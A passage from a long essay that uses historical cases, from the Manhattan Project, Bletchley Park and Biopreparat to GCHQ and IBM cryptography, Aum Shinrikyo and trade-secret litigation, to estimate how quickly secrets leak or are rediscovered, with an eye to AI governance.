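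Even this tiny group may have leaked. Sam Rayburn, the Speaker of the House, later recalled seeing one of the seven talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn said he took the reporter aside and told him that a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. Edmondson suspects the story is simplified and points out that a reporter with one source would have struggled to publish it in wartime anyway. If the story is true, one of seven carefully chosen insiders told a journalist, and the secret survived because the journalist didn't publish it.

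Other members of Congress noticed signs of the project. Albert Engel, a representative from Michigan who often investigated military waste, became suspicious of Oak Ridge because officials wouldn't let him visit. In February 1945 he threatened to object to the next budget. Stimson had to promise him a tour, and Engel and four colleagues saw the plant in May. The National Counterintelligence Center writes that the episode convinced Stimson and Groves that more and more members would demand information. Three months after the tour, the bombing of Hiroshima made the project public. If it had needed five more years of funding, it might not have stayed hidden from Congress.

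### What Moscow received

In September 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed, a spy in London told the Soviet Union that Britain had decided to build an atomic bomb, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of the historian David Holloway's book on the Soviet program. Army and FBI agents later caught people passing information from the Manhattan Project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, but did not discover the more serious spying at Los Alamos until after the war.

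Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, supplied a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its important dimensions and explained implosion. Theodore Hall, a physicist who volunteered to spy at 19, separately supplied the same design, along with information on enriching uranium. David Greenglass, an army machinist, delivered a physical sample of part of the trigger. A fourth spy, the army technician Oscar Seborer, stayed hidden much longer, until declassified records revealed in 2019 what he had done (Gibson, 2025, *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies*).

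The bomb design that spies supplied was particularly useful to the Soviet Union because the country lacked good uranium ore. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* explains that the Western allies had bought up most of the world's supply, and that the poor ore left to the Soviets was better suited to making plutonium than to enriching uranium. A plutonium bomb is harder to design than a uranium bomb. Getting the design from two spies also helped, because Soviet scientists feared that the FBI had planted false information and that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed.

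Fuchs and Hall both said that they had set out to reveal much less than they did. In his 1950 confession, extracted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, Fuchs wrote that at first he meant to tell the Russians only that work on the bomb was going on. Hall made a similar claim in the 1990s, although Soviet records from 1944 suggest that he wanted to keep Moscow up to date on the experiments from the start. If Fuchs's account is accurate, he gave away the existence secret first and the method later.

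Historians disagree about how much time the spies saved. Holloway thinks that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without them by 1951 or 1952, two or three years later than its actual test in August 1949. Michael Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists had to check everything so carefully, but he agrees that the spies removed a lot of uncertainty. John Earl Haynes, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, says that spying let the Soviets build the bomb with a fraction of the time, money and manpower the Americans had needed.

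Haynes's claim doesn't fit the numbers well. Wellerstein cites estimates that the Soviet project used about 600,000 people, more than the American one. Its full-scale phase took four years, from Hiroshima to the first Soviet test, compared with about three for the Americans. Holloway's estimate of two or three years seems the best guess, though it rests on his judgment as a historian rather than a calculation.

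The spies might have saved more time if Moscow had trusted them. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that their reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project, couldn't tell his colleagues where his ideas came from, so he offered them in seminars as suggestions. The bombing of Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to give Kurchatov whatever he asked for, almost four years after Moscow had learned of the Allied bomb project.

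The worst leaks of the method came from Los Alamos, the smallest of the three main sites. Four of the some 2,000 people there were known Soviet spies, or about one in 500, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 across the whole project. The people at Los Alamos knew more, and Oppenheimer had insisted that the senior scientists talk to one another. Adding 10,000 construction workers at Hanford would have done much less damage to the secrecy of the method than adding one more spy like Fuchs.

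### Bletchley Park

The British codebreakers faced a different problem, because so many of them had to know the secret. They worked for the Government Code and Cypher School, the forerunner of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, at Bletchley Park, a country estate northwest of London. Including outlying stations, it had about 9,000 staff in early 1945, roughly three quarters of them women. The codebreakers read messages encrypted with Enigma, the German armed forces' main cipher machine, and with a more complex machine that the high command used. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra.

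Laborers at Hanford could pour concrete for a year without learning what the building was for, but the translators at Bletchley who read German generals' orders knew that Britain had broken the generals' ciphers. The clerks who indexed the messages knew too, as did many of the naval servicewomen who ran the bombes, the machines that searched for Enigma settings. Nobody has a reliable count of the people who knew, but there must have been thousands.

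Compartmentalization at Bletchley Park protected the method of breaking Enigma better than the fact that it had been broken. Staff in different huts did not discuss their work with each other. Hut 6 broke army and air force Enigma messages and passed them to Hut 3, which translated them and judged their importance. A person in Hut 3 could read the messages without being able to explain how Hut 6 had broken them. Everyone signed the Official Secrets Act, which made disclosure a crime, and supervisors told them never to talk about the work, even to their families.

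The government also had to use Ultra without revealing it. Special units carried the intelligence to a short list of commanders, who could act on it only if the Germans would have another explanation for the result. For example, before attacking a supply convoy that the codebreakers had located, the British might send a reconnaissance plane where the ships' crews could see it. The British missed some opportunities because of this rule, but without it the Germans could have discovered the secret from British successes alone.

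German officers suspected more than once that Enigma had been broken. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, asked for investigations, and each time the experts assured him that the machine was secure. In 1942 the navy nevertheless added a fourth rotor to the U-boats' machines, and Bletchley could not read their Atlantic messages for about ten months. Britain kept its advantage partly because the German experts trusted their own machine, much as the Manhattan Project benefited from German physicists' confidence in their own research.

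Moscow found out about the codebreaking during the war. John Cairncross, a British civil servant and Soviet agent, worked in Hut 3 in 1942 and 1943 and smuggled out decrypted messages, including material on German preparations for the battle of Kursk. Britain was already sending Moscow some of this intelligence but disguising its source, which Cairncross's messages revealed. He confessed to British investigators in 1964, and the public learned in 1979 that he had been a spy.

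The British public heard about Ultra much later than the Soviet government did. Frederick Winterbotham, who had organized its distribution to commanders, described it in *The Ultra Secret* in 1974, and the government let the book appear. The British staff had been remarkably discreet, but people outside Britain had already revealed part of the story. Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma in 1932 and shared their methods with Britain and France in 1939. The Polish historian Władysław Kozaczuk wrote about their success in 1967, and Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with them, published his own account in 1973.

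This record gives a rough upper limit on how often such people expose a secret. If 3,000 insiders kept quiet from 1945 to 1974, that would be 87,000 person-years, ignoring deaths. At the FBI hair analysts' rate, the group would have produced about 380 revealing disclosures. If it produced none, a standard statistical rule puts the rate per person below about 3 in 87,000 a year, less than a hundredth of the analysts' rate. Bletchley is famous because its secret held, so it overstates how discreet people generally are. But it proves that thousands of insiders can keep something's existence secret from the public for decades, which a simple rule that large groups leak would not predict.

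Most of that silence came after the war ended in 1945, so the war can't explain it. The veterans had a legal duty to keep quiet, a habit of not talking, and pride in having kept the secret. They also had little reason to object to what they had done. Few had a motive to speak, such as a belief that Bletchley had harmed innocent people.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet biological weapons program could not rely on comparable pride, because it violated a treaty. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons. A year later it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made drugs, vaccines and other biotechnology products. Ken Alibek, its deputy head, later put its staff at more than 30,000 and that of the whole program, including the army's own laboratories, at about 60,000. Both figures are one insider's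 estimates and include people with ordinary jobs.

The civilian cover worked well because some of it was true. Biopreparat's institutes did make medicines, and a visitor to a vaccine laboratory would expect to see dangerous microbes and fermentation tanks. Staff who needed an explanation for suspicious work could be told they were preparing defenses against an American biological attack. The number of people who understood that the program was offensive is unknown but probably ran into the thousands. Far fewer could have described more than their own institute.

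The army almost exposed the program in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory was part of the same weapons effort as Biopreparat but did not belong to it. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The KGB, the secret police, confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists hid tissue samples and notes.

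Reports reached the West within months, and in 1980 the US government publicly suggested that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. From then on, the program was at best a shallow secret. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who investigated the outbreak, considered the meat story plausible for years. He settled the question only after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could take a team to the city. In 1994, he and his colleagues showed in *Science* that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, had admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

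In the meantime, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, had defected to Britain during a business trip to France in October 1989. He told British intelligence what the outbreak could not reveal: that the civilian network was a weapons program, that it was much larger than Western governments had thought, and that its scientists were working on antibiotic-resistant plague. Alibek, who had seen more of the program than Pasechnik, defected to the United States in 1992 and described plants that could produce anthrax and smallpox by the ton.

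Britain and the United States raised Pasechnik's disclosure privately with Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, in 1990, and their experts visited several of the sites in January 1991. For a while, all three governments knew about the program but did not tell their citizens. Alibek reached a wide audience only in 1998 and 1999, when he gave interviews and published his memoir, *Biohazard*.

Pasechnik was one of 30,000 workers, and it took 16 years for an insider like him to reach a Western government. A leak rate calculated from this would be a poor guide to other organizations, because it would reflect how few opportunities the workers had to leak as well as how discreet they were. Most of his colleagues could not travel abroad, no Soviet newspaper would have printed their story, and the KGB watched them.

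### What did the work

| | Manhattan Project | Bletchley Park | Biopreparat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 125,310 at its peak | About 9,000 at its peak | More than 30,000 |
| Insiders | Perhaps 1,250 at the peak | Thousands | Unknown, probably thousands |
| When rival governments learned | Moscow from 1941; Germany and Japan in August 1945 | Moscow by 1943; Germany not during the war | Suspicions from 1980, an insider's account in 1989 |
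| When the public learned | August 1945 | 1974 | The 1990s |

The Manhattan Project stayed secret mainly because it had few insiders, but its short life also helped. If 1,250 people kept the secret for three years, that comes to 3,750 person-years, a small fraction of Bletchley's total. The project's huge workforce makes its secrecy look more impressive than it was, because most of the workers had nothing decisive to reveal and those who did had to keep quiet for only a few years.

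Patriotism probably did more than punishment to keep both wartime projects secret. Groves's officers usually reprimanded people who talked carelessly and warned them about the Espionage Act, and the Manhattan Project's official historians attributed its security largely to patriotism and loyalty to the troops. Patriotism did not stop Fuchs, Hall and Cairncross from spying, because their loyalties lay elsewhere. Biopreparat's secrecy depended heavily on fear and closed borders, and Pasechnik was able to defect when he traveled to Paris.

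A private company can copy the compartmentalization by limiting a secret to a few people, splitting orders among suppliers and giving a project a dull name. But it has no censor to call if a columnist discovers its laboratory, and appealing to the columnist's patriotism would probably make the story more newsworthy. It also cannot stop employees from going abroad. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that private firms have nothing comparable to the government's security clearance system, and that industrial spies face lighter penalties, so money is more likely to tempt them.

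Companies helped keep the atomic bomb project secret. DuPont built and ran the Hanford plant, and thousands of smaller firms worked as contractors. Army officers inspected their files, checked their recruitment and read their stock market filings to prevent leaks. A company that wants to hide a breakthrough from the government doesn't have that help.

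## Do small teams keep dangerous discoveries longer?

Making material for an atomic bomb takes factories, but one mathematician can find a new way to make or break codes and write it up on a few sheets of paper. If small groups keep secrets better, discoveries like the mathematician's should stay secret longest. In two of the best-documented examples, both from cryptography, few people knew the secret, though they worked for very large organizations.

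### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and somebody had to deliver it safely. In public-key cryptography, the receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a private key for decrypting it. The keys are mathematically related, but working out the private key from the public one would take impractically long.

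James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the idea as early as 1970, according to the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's inspiration to an unknown wartime researcher at Bell Telephone, who suggested that the receiver of a call could add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the receiver would know what he had added and could subtract it. Ellis thought a mathematical version was possible but couldn't find one.

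For three years, nobody else at GCHQ found a workable method of non-secret encryption. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, then heard about the problem and, by his own account, solved it in an evening. In his method, described in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (1973), the receiver chooses two large prime numbers and sends out only their product. Anyone can encrypt a message with the product, but decrypting it requires the primes, which ordinary computers have no quick way to recover. Two months later, his colleague Malcolm Williamson described a method based on different mathematics in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974).

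Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976 without knowing about Ellis's work. In 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT announced essentially the same method as Cocks's, now known as RSA after their initials. GCHQ did not publicly claim the earlier discoveries until December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. Its evidence was its own internal papers, but Diffie accepted the claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

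Diffie met Ellis in 1982, and The Irish Times' *Crypto Wars* reports that Ellis told him "you did more with it than we did" but revealed nothing else. The remark disclosed that GCHQ had made the discovery to the person best able to understand it. It had no effect on cryptography because the method was already in print.

GCHQ's secret was unusually easy to keep because the agency didn't use it. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, Cocks recalls that his colleagues considered the method seriously and decided, correctly at the time, that it was too expensive, so they had no equipment to order and no embassies or army units to train. But telling so few people also shortened GCHQ's lead. A number theorist could probably have solved Ellis's problem in 1970, but the agency took three years to show it to one.

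### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages that cash machines send to a central computer. The resulting cipher became an American national standard in 1977, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). While designing it, the IBM team discovered a powerful attack on ciphers that outsiders later called differential cryptanalysis. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) names ten developers at two IBM sites, including himself, and mentions several consultants. The NSA advised the team, so some of the agency's staff also knew about the attack.

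The attacker gets a machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way. DES mixes in the secret key by flipping some of the message's bits. The same key flips the same bits in both messages, so the difference between them stays the same, whatever the key is. The next step uses lookup tables called S-boxes, which change the difference but make some results more likely than others. In Coppersmith's example, a certain input difference to one S-box can produce only 8 of the 16 possible output differences. One of those 8 comes from 8 of the 32 possible input pairs, when an even spread across all 16 would give 2. DES repeats these steps in 16 rounds. An attacker who follows the most likely differences through the rounds and tries enough messages can work out the key.

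The IBM team knew this by 1974 and chose S-boxes that made the attack very hard. The government published the whole cipher but not the reasons for its design. Coppersmith explains that the team kept quiet after discussions with the NSA because the reasons would have revealed the technique. He says the technique worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

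This was a shallow secret, in Pozen's terms, because everyone could see that IBM was hiding its design rules. Many people suspected that IBM had built in a weakness for the NSA to exploit. Anyone could study the S-boxes, and researchers worked out several of the rules from them, but the attack stayed out of the open literature for well over a decade.

Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, began investigating differential cryptanalysis in 1988. The next year Shamir demonstrated an attack on a weakened, eight-round version of DES without explaining the method. For a few months, the world knew only that such an attack was possible. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, in an attack on a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990) soon followed with an attack that broke eight-round DES in a few minutes on a personal computer.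 The full cipher was much stronger. Biham and Shamir later estimated that an attacker would have to get the target machine to encrypt about 160 trillion chosen messages to break it. Coppersmith confirmed in 1994 that this strength was deliberate.

### The secret and the lead

How well these secrets held depends on whether one measures secrecy or the organization's exclusive lead. The secret lasts until the public learns that the organization had made the discovery, but the lead ends earlier if outsiders publish the same discovery.

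| Discovery | Known inside | Published by outsiders | Exclusive lead | Confirmed by insiders | Secret lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | 1970 | 1976 | 6 years | 1997 | 27 years |
| RSA method | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years | 1997 | 24 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years | 1994 | 20 years |

GCHQ kept its secret longer than IBM, but its lead was much shorter. For the last 20 years of secrecy, it protected little more than the fact that it had been first. For a dangerous capability, the lead matters more than how long the secret lasts, because the lead is how long the holder can do something nobody else can.

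The leads are upper limits, since another government could have secretly made the same discoveries or stolen them. The KGB had a spy inside GCHQ, Geoffrey Prime, until 1977. He was a Russian-language linguist, and no public evidence shows that he saw Ellis's or Cocks's papers.

As far as anyone knows, none of these leads ended because an insider leaked the secret. The number of insiders also doesn't explain why IBM's lead lasted so much longer, since IBM and the NSA together probably had at least as many as GCHQ. A more likely reason is that more outsiders wanted to solve GCHQ's problem. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was already working on a version of it in 1974, whereas few academics seriously tried to break modern ciphers before the 1980s.

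Both cases are in the table because somebody eventually confirmed them. According to Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Shamir challenged Coppersmith to say that he had found no stronger attack on DES since the 1970s, and Coppersmith chose not to answer. He may have had nothing to disclose, but if he had found a stronger attack, the small team's best-kept secret is missing from the evidence.

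### Two physicists who had to tell someone

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Most physicists who had considered the question assumed it would take tons. The actual amount was dozens of times larger than their estimate, but an aircraft could still carry it. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*, Peierls typed their memorandum himself because they didn't want to trust a secretary.

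Frisch and Peierls could not keep the secret between them, because they feared German scientists would have the same idea and only a government could respond. The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* traces the document from their professor, Mark Oliphant, to the government adviser Henry Tizard, who had a committee set up to investigate. The MAUD Committee, as it was known, barred the two men from membership because they were refugees, then took them on as consultants. It divided the research among four universities and brought in the chemical company ICI. In the summer of 1941 it reported that a bomb was feasible and estimated the cost of a plant to make the uranium.

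Moscow knew of Britain's decision to build a bomb by September, 18 months after Peierls typed the memorandum. Historians disagree about the source. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* names the spy John Cairncross, then private secretary to a minister. A letter in The New York Review of Books cites a KGB footnote naming the diplomat Donald Maclean, and adds that Cairncross denied passing on the atomic information. Either man would have learned the secret from government papers, without doing any of the research.

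A second leak came from Peierls's own assistant, Klaus Fuchs. Peierls, who hadn't trusted a secretary, hired Fuchs in May 1941. *Yellow Notebook No.1*, Vassiliev's notes from KGB files, records that Soviet military intelligence recruited Fuchs that August.

The same files show how easily a researcher could let the secret slip. In March 1942 Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at Columbia University in New York, was walking a friend to the subway and told him to imagine a bomb that could destroy the whole city. The friend scoffed. Annoyed, Hiskey said he was working on one and described the project. He swore the friend to silence, but the friend was a Soviet agent and wrote a report. Moscow judged it accurate, though exaggerated in many respects.

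How many people know about a discovery depends on what it is for. GCHQ could leave public-key cryptography in its files because the agency didn't need it. Frisch and Peierls believed that doing nothing might lose the war, and every step toward a bomb brought in more people.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, had about 10,000 members in Japan, but only a small team developed its nerve gas, sarin. The chemist Masami Tsuchiya and a few colleagues first made some in late 1993. In June 1994, cult members released sarin at night in the city of Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police at first suspected a local man whose wife was in a coma from the gas.

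Fumes and chemical residue exposed the cult's sarin production. In July 1994, people living near its compound at the foot of Mount Fuji complained of foul fumes. Police took soil samples and by November had found a chemical left when sarin breaks down. A national newspaper, the *Yomiuri Shimbun*, reported the finding on January 1, 1995, and the cult hurried to hide its equipment and destroy its stocks. Police planned a raid for March 22. On March 20, apparently to disrupt the raid, members released hastily made sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and injuring thousands.

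The team kept its secret from the police for about a year. A larger team might have leaked sooner, but shrinking the team would not have reduced the fumes much. The police had the soil result about four months before the subway attack, which was early enough to matter, so they failed to act as much as they failed to detect.

### One person with many teams' secrets

People a small team has never met may also have access to its secrets. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had administered computer systems for the NSA in Hawaii, gave journalists documents on PRISM and dozens of other programs, including some run by GCHQ. The US House intelligence committee later estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, though Snowden has disputed official counts of this kind. Most of the teams whose work he exposed had never worked with him. If five people keep a discovery on a shared network,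 the administrators who can copy the files also count as insiders, even if they couldn't explain what the files contain.

A small laboratory can expose the work of much larger ones if one member trusts the wrong colleague. Vassiliev's notes describe a Soviet source code-named "Eric", who worked at an atomic research laboratory in Cambridge, England, during the war. In 1944 a colleague left for Canada and gave Eric his personal key to the library of secret reports. Soviet officers had the key copied, and Eric brought them research that his laboratory had received in an exchange with larger American ones.

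Compartmentalization protected some of the NSA's secrets from Snowden. His documents revealed Bullrun, a program for defeating widely used encryption, but contained few details of which systems the agency could break or how. The NSA restricted those details more tightly and instructed analysts in its briefing material not to ask about them.

### Why risky ideas start in small teams

Agencies restrict access partly to limit the damage from such leaks. In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue that this internal secrecy, which keeps information from colleagues and superiors as well as foreigners, also changes what agencies invent. In their model, a researcher has a risky idea that a manager must approve. The idea needs a pilot study that would embarrass whoever authorized it, and deploying the finished product would also be politically damaging. Whoever makes each decision suffers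 the full harm from it, while the other suffers only part, because he can say that he didn't know or didn't decide.

Suppose both people face the same costs and want the same results. Let k be the cost of the pilot, c the cost of deployment, x the share that falls on the person who didn't decide, q the chance that the pilot succeeds, and B the expected benefit if it does. If the researcher has to ask permission, the manager approves the pilot only when

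k < q(B − c)

If she can work in secret, she pays for the pilot herself but leaves most of the deployment cost to the manager. She goes ahead when

k < q(B − xc)

Since x is less than 1, some pilots pass the researcher's test but fail the manager's. In an invented case with B = 100, c = 40, x = 0.25 and q = 0.2, the manager will accept a pilot that costs up to 12, and the researcher will accept one that costs up to 18, so a pilot that costs 15 happens only in secret.

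Joseph and Poznansky show that the manager may choose not to monitor the researcher even when monitoring is free and perfect, because he doesn't want to find out about the pilot. As long as he doesn't know, he bears a quarter of its cost, 3.75, for an expected gain of 12. If he asks, he must either bear the full cost of 15 or shut the work down and get nothing.

Their first case is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control. In 1953 the agency's director, Allen Dulles, gave the chemist Sidney Gottlieb $300,000 without the usual financial controls. Gottlieb's team gave LSD to people without their knowledge, and by one account only he and one other officer knew exactly what the program was doing. After an army employee, Frank Olson, was secretly drugged and later fell to his death, Dulles sent Gottlieb a critical letter but did not have the wider program audited. The public learned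 of MKULTRA only in the 1970s.

The second case is CORONA, the first American reconnaissance satellite. Air Force Secretary Donald Quarles forbade his staff to build even a mock-up without his approval and refused to fund serious development. Some of the staff then planned to cancel the project publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it well. Gottlieb never explained why he hid the details from his superiors. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957 made the US government much more interested in satellites, so nobody can tell how far CORONA would have got through secrecy alone. A team of the same size outside the CIA would have had to find its own money, probably from people who would have asked about its work.

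The model also doesn't measure how long secrets last. It does suggest that small teams might produce more than their share of alarming secrets, even if they are no better at keeping them, because they get the ideas that a manager would reject in the open. It also implies that a government can't rely on asking the head of an organization what his staff have discovered, since he may have taken care not to know.

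### When someone else finds it

Restricting access inside an organization does not prevent independent rediscovery, which ended both the GCHQ and IBM leads. Simultaneous discovery is common in science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and in 1961 Robert Merton reported a study of 264. The economist Jacob Schmookler objected that many such pairs were really different inventions under one name. Cocks's method and RSA, for example, differ slightly, though either would have given a government the same capability.

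Neither list gives a rate, because nobody knows how many discoveries no one else would have made. Publication prevents many duplicate discoveries, since people usually stop looking for something once they have read about it. They have no such reason to stop when a discovery is secret, so secret discoveries may be rediscovered more often than the published record suggests.

Governments and criminals collect software flaws that a program's maker doesn't know about, and researchers can estimate how often somebody else finds the same ones. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of about 200 flaws and estimated that outsiders discovered 5.7 per cent of them within a year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris used public records of more than 4,000 flaws and put the figure at 15 to 20 per cent. People who collect flaws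 for attacks probably prefer obscure ones, which could explain the lower rate in the private collection.

The cryptographic leads suggest rediscovery rates in roughly the same range. If rediscovery arrives at a steady rate, a lead of 16 years suggests a rate of about 0.06 a year, and leads of six and four years suggest 0.17 and 0.25. Each figure rests on one case, so the agreement may be luck. The Bletchley veterans' record implies a leak rate below 3 in 87,000 per person each year. At that rate, even 1,000 insiders would have a combined leak rate below 0.035 a year, so they would be more likely to lose their lead to an outsider's discovery than to a leak.

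The holder's size has some effect on the chance of rediscovery. In the early 1970s, agencies such as the NSA employed a large share of the world's skilled cryptographers, which left fewer people outside to repeat their work, and a small team can't hire its potential rivals in this way. Fewer people can also repeat a discovery that requires a very expensive machine, and a large organization is more likely to own one.

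How long a discovery stays secret depends mostly on how many capable people are looking and whether they know there is something to find, as with Szilard's chain reaction. In 1989 Shamir showed other cryptographers that an attack on eight-round DES existed, and Murphy published the method within about a year, though he may have found it without Shamir's demonstration. AI models can now search for mathematical results too, and in 2026 they found new weaknesses in cryptography, so a team of ten that discovers one probably can't count on keeping it secret for 16 years, as IBM did.

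## Do large companies lose trade secrets faster than small ones?

Businesses hold far more secrets than weapons laboratories or codebreaking agencies do, and economists and courts have recorded the ways many of them got out. These records are good evidence of how secrets escape but much weaker evidence of whether company size matters, because nobody has counted how many secrets large and small companies held.

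US federal law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable partly because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by fair means, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. The owner doesn't have to register a trade secret, and it can last forever. But a company that does nothing to protect its secret can't sue when somebody takes it.

Courts generally expect less elaborate secrecy measures from a small firm than from a large one. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, describes Google's measures. The company has guards, cameras and badge readers, logs file transfers, makes every employee sign a confidentiality agreement, and limits its most sensitive documents to staff whose jobs involve them.

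### How quickly rivals find out

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American firms that is still the best-known estimate of how fast industrial secrets leak. Rivals generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. The decision is close to an existence secret and the workings are a method secret, so firms kept neither kind for long. If exposures come at a steady rate, an average wait of one year means a rate of one a year, which is four times the highest rediscovery rate suggested by the cryptographic leads.

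Information leaked through different channels in different industries. In some, engineers often changed employers and talked to friends at other firms. In others, suppliers and customers passed on what they had seen, and rivals studied patent applications or took products apart. Some firms hardly tried to keep secrets because they thought it was hopeless. Processes tended to leak more slowly than products, probably because a firm can use a process in its own plant without showing it to customers.

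Mansfield compared industries rather than firms of different sizes, so the survey doesn't test the rule of thumb. Judging by the channels through which secrets leak, headcount matters for some secrets and not for others. A firm with more engineers has more people who might leave for a competitor, but its size doesn't affect how easily a rival can take its product apart.

The size of the rivals may matter too, because a rival with a large research staff is probably better at making sense of a leaked hint. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) measured how long American firms took to cite scientific papers. Research took about twice as long to reach the slowest industries as the fastest, and it spread faster where firms did more research of their own. The papers were public, so these delays measure how quickly firms absorb knowledge, not how quickly secrets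 leak.

A rival that knows how something works still has to build it. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, examined 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, legally imitating one took about 70 per cent of the innovator's time and 65 per cent of the cost. Suppose a firm spends four years developing a product, and a rival learns how it works a year after launch. The rival then needs about 2.8 years to imitate it, so the innovator's lead is about 3.8 years, of which secrecy provides only one. A rival that starts work when it first hears about the project could catch up sooner.

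### Which firms rely on secrecy

Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh reported in 2000 on a survey of 1,478 industrial research laboratories in the United States. On average, the laboratories judged secrecy effective for about half of their new products, roughly the same share as for getting to market first and well above the 35 per cent for patents. For new processes, they rated secrecy more effective than any other method.

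In 2001, Anthony Arundel examined firm size using answers from up to 2,849 European firms that did research. Firms of every size tended to value secrecy more than patents. Small firms were more likely than large ones to prefer secrecy for products, but size made no difference for processes. Arundel thought this gave only weak support to the idea that secrecy is worth more to small firms.

A firm can prefer secrecy to patents without being good at keeping secrets. Patents are expensive to obtain and much more expensive to defend in court, and they make the invention public. A firm of 20 people that can't afford a lawsuit might choose secrecy even if its secrets usually leaked within six months, while a large firm with its own lawyers might patent inventions it could have hidden for a decade.

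Small firms may also have more to hide for their size. In data from 108 American firms, Mansfield found that the largest did more than their share of basic research in most industries, but generally less than their share of research aimed at entirely new products and processes. If that also holds for AI, small companies, like small teams inside agencies, could produce more than their share of surprises.

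### Who ends up in court

David Almeling and colleagues studied trade secret cases in which federal courts issued written opinions between 1950 and 2008. In more than 85 per cent of them, the owner already knew the accused person or company as an employee or business partner. In the 2008 cases, about six in ten of the accused were current or former employees and about three in ten were business partners. In a later study of state appeals courts, the same researchers found that employees and business partners together made up more than 90 per cent of the accused.

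In 2016 Congress passed a law that let companies bring trade secret cases under federal law, partly because of concern about foreign hackers. David Levine and Christopher Seaman examined nearly 500 cases from its first year. Most still involved former employees or business partners, and few involved hacking from abroad.

These are shares of lawsuits, and the shares of leaks could be very different. A company can sue only if it knows that somebody took a secret and has a good idea who. It will probably suspect an engineer who leaves for a competitor, but it may never notice a hacker. Some secrets are also easier to steal unnoticed. Firms told Mansfield that they hesitated to send manufacturing processes abroad because they would struggle to tell whether a foreign firm was copying them. Rivals who learn a secret lawfully, through the channels in Mansfield's survey, don't appear in court.

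The statistics also don't show whether large or small companies lose secrets more often. Even if employees or partners made up 85 per cent of the accused in both groups, one group could be losing secrets ten times as often as the other. Small companies might also sue less because they can't afford to. The cases do show that any count of insiders should include business partners.

### Renaissance and Theranos

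Headcount alone predicts little about how long a company keeps its secrets, as two well-known companies show. Renaissance Technologies, an investment firm, has kept its trading methods secret for decades. Theranos, a startup that claimed to run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood, lost its main secret about two years after it started testing patients.

| | Renaissance Technologies | Theranos |
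|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1982 | 2003 |
| Headcount | About 300 | About 800 in 2015 |
| What it hid | How its trading models work | That its device could do few of its tests |
| Outside money | Main fund closed to outsiders | More than $700 million |
| Outcome | Methods still secret | Exposed in October 2015 |

Renaissance has a shallow secret, because everyone in finance knows it has a method worth hiding. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market*, its Medallion fund earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Simons encouraged his researchers to share their work with one another instead of relying on compartmentalization.

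In 2003 Renaissance sued two scientists who had left for a competitor, Millennium, accusing them of taking its secrets. Zuckerman writes that Millennium eventually agreed to part with them and paid Renaissance $20 million. If about 100 people knew the methods at any time over those 30 years, one alleged disclosure in 3,000 person-years is a low rate. At the FBI hair analysts' rate, there would have been about 13 disclosures.

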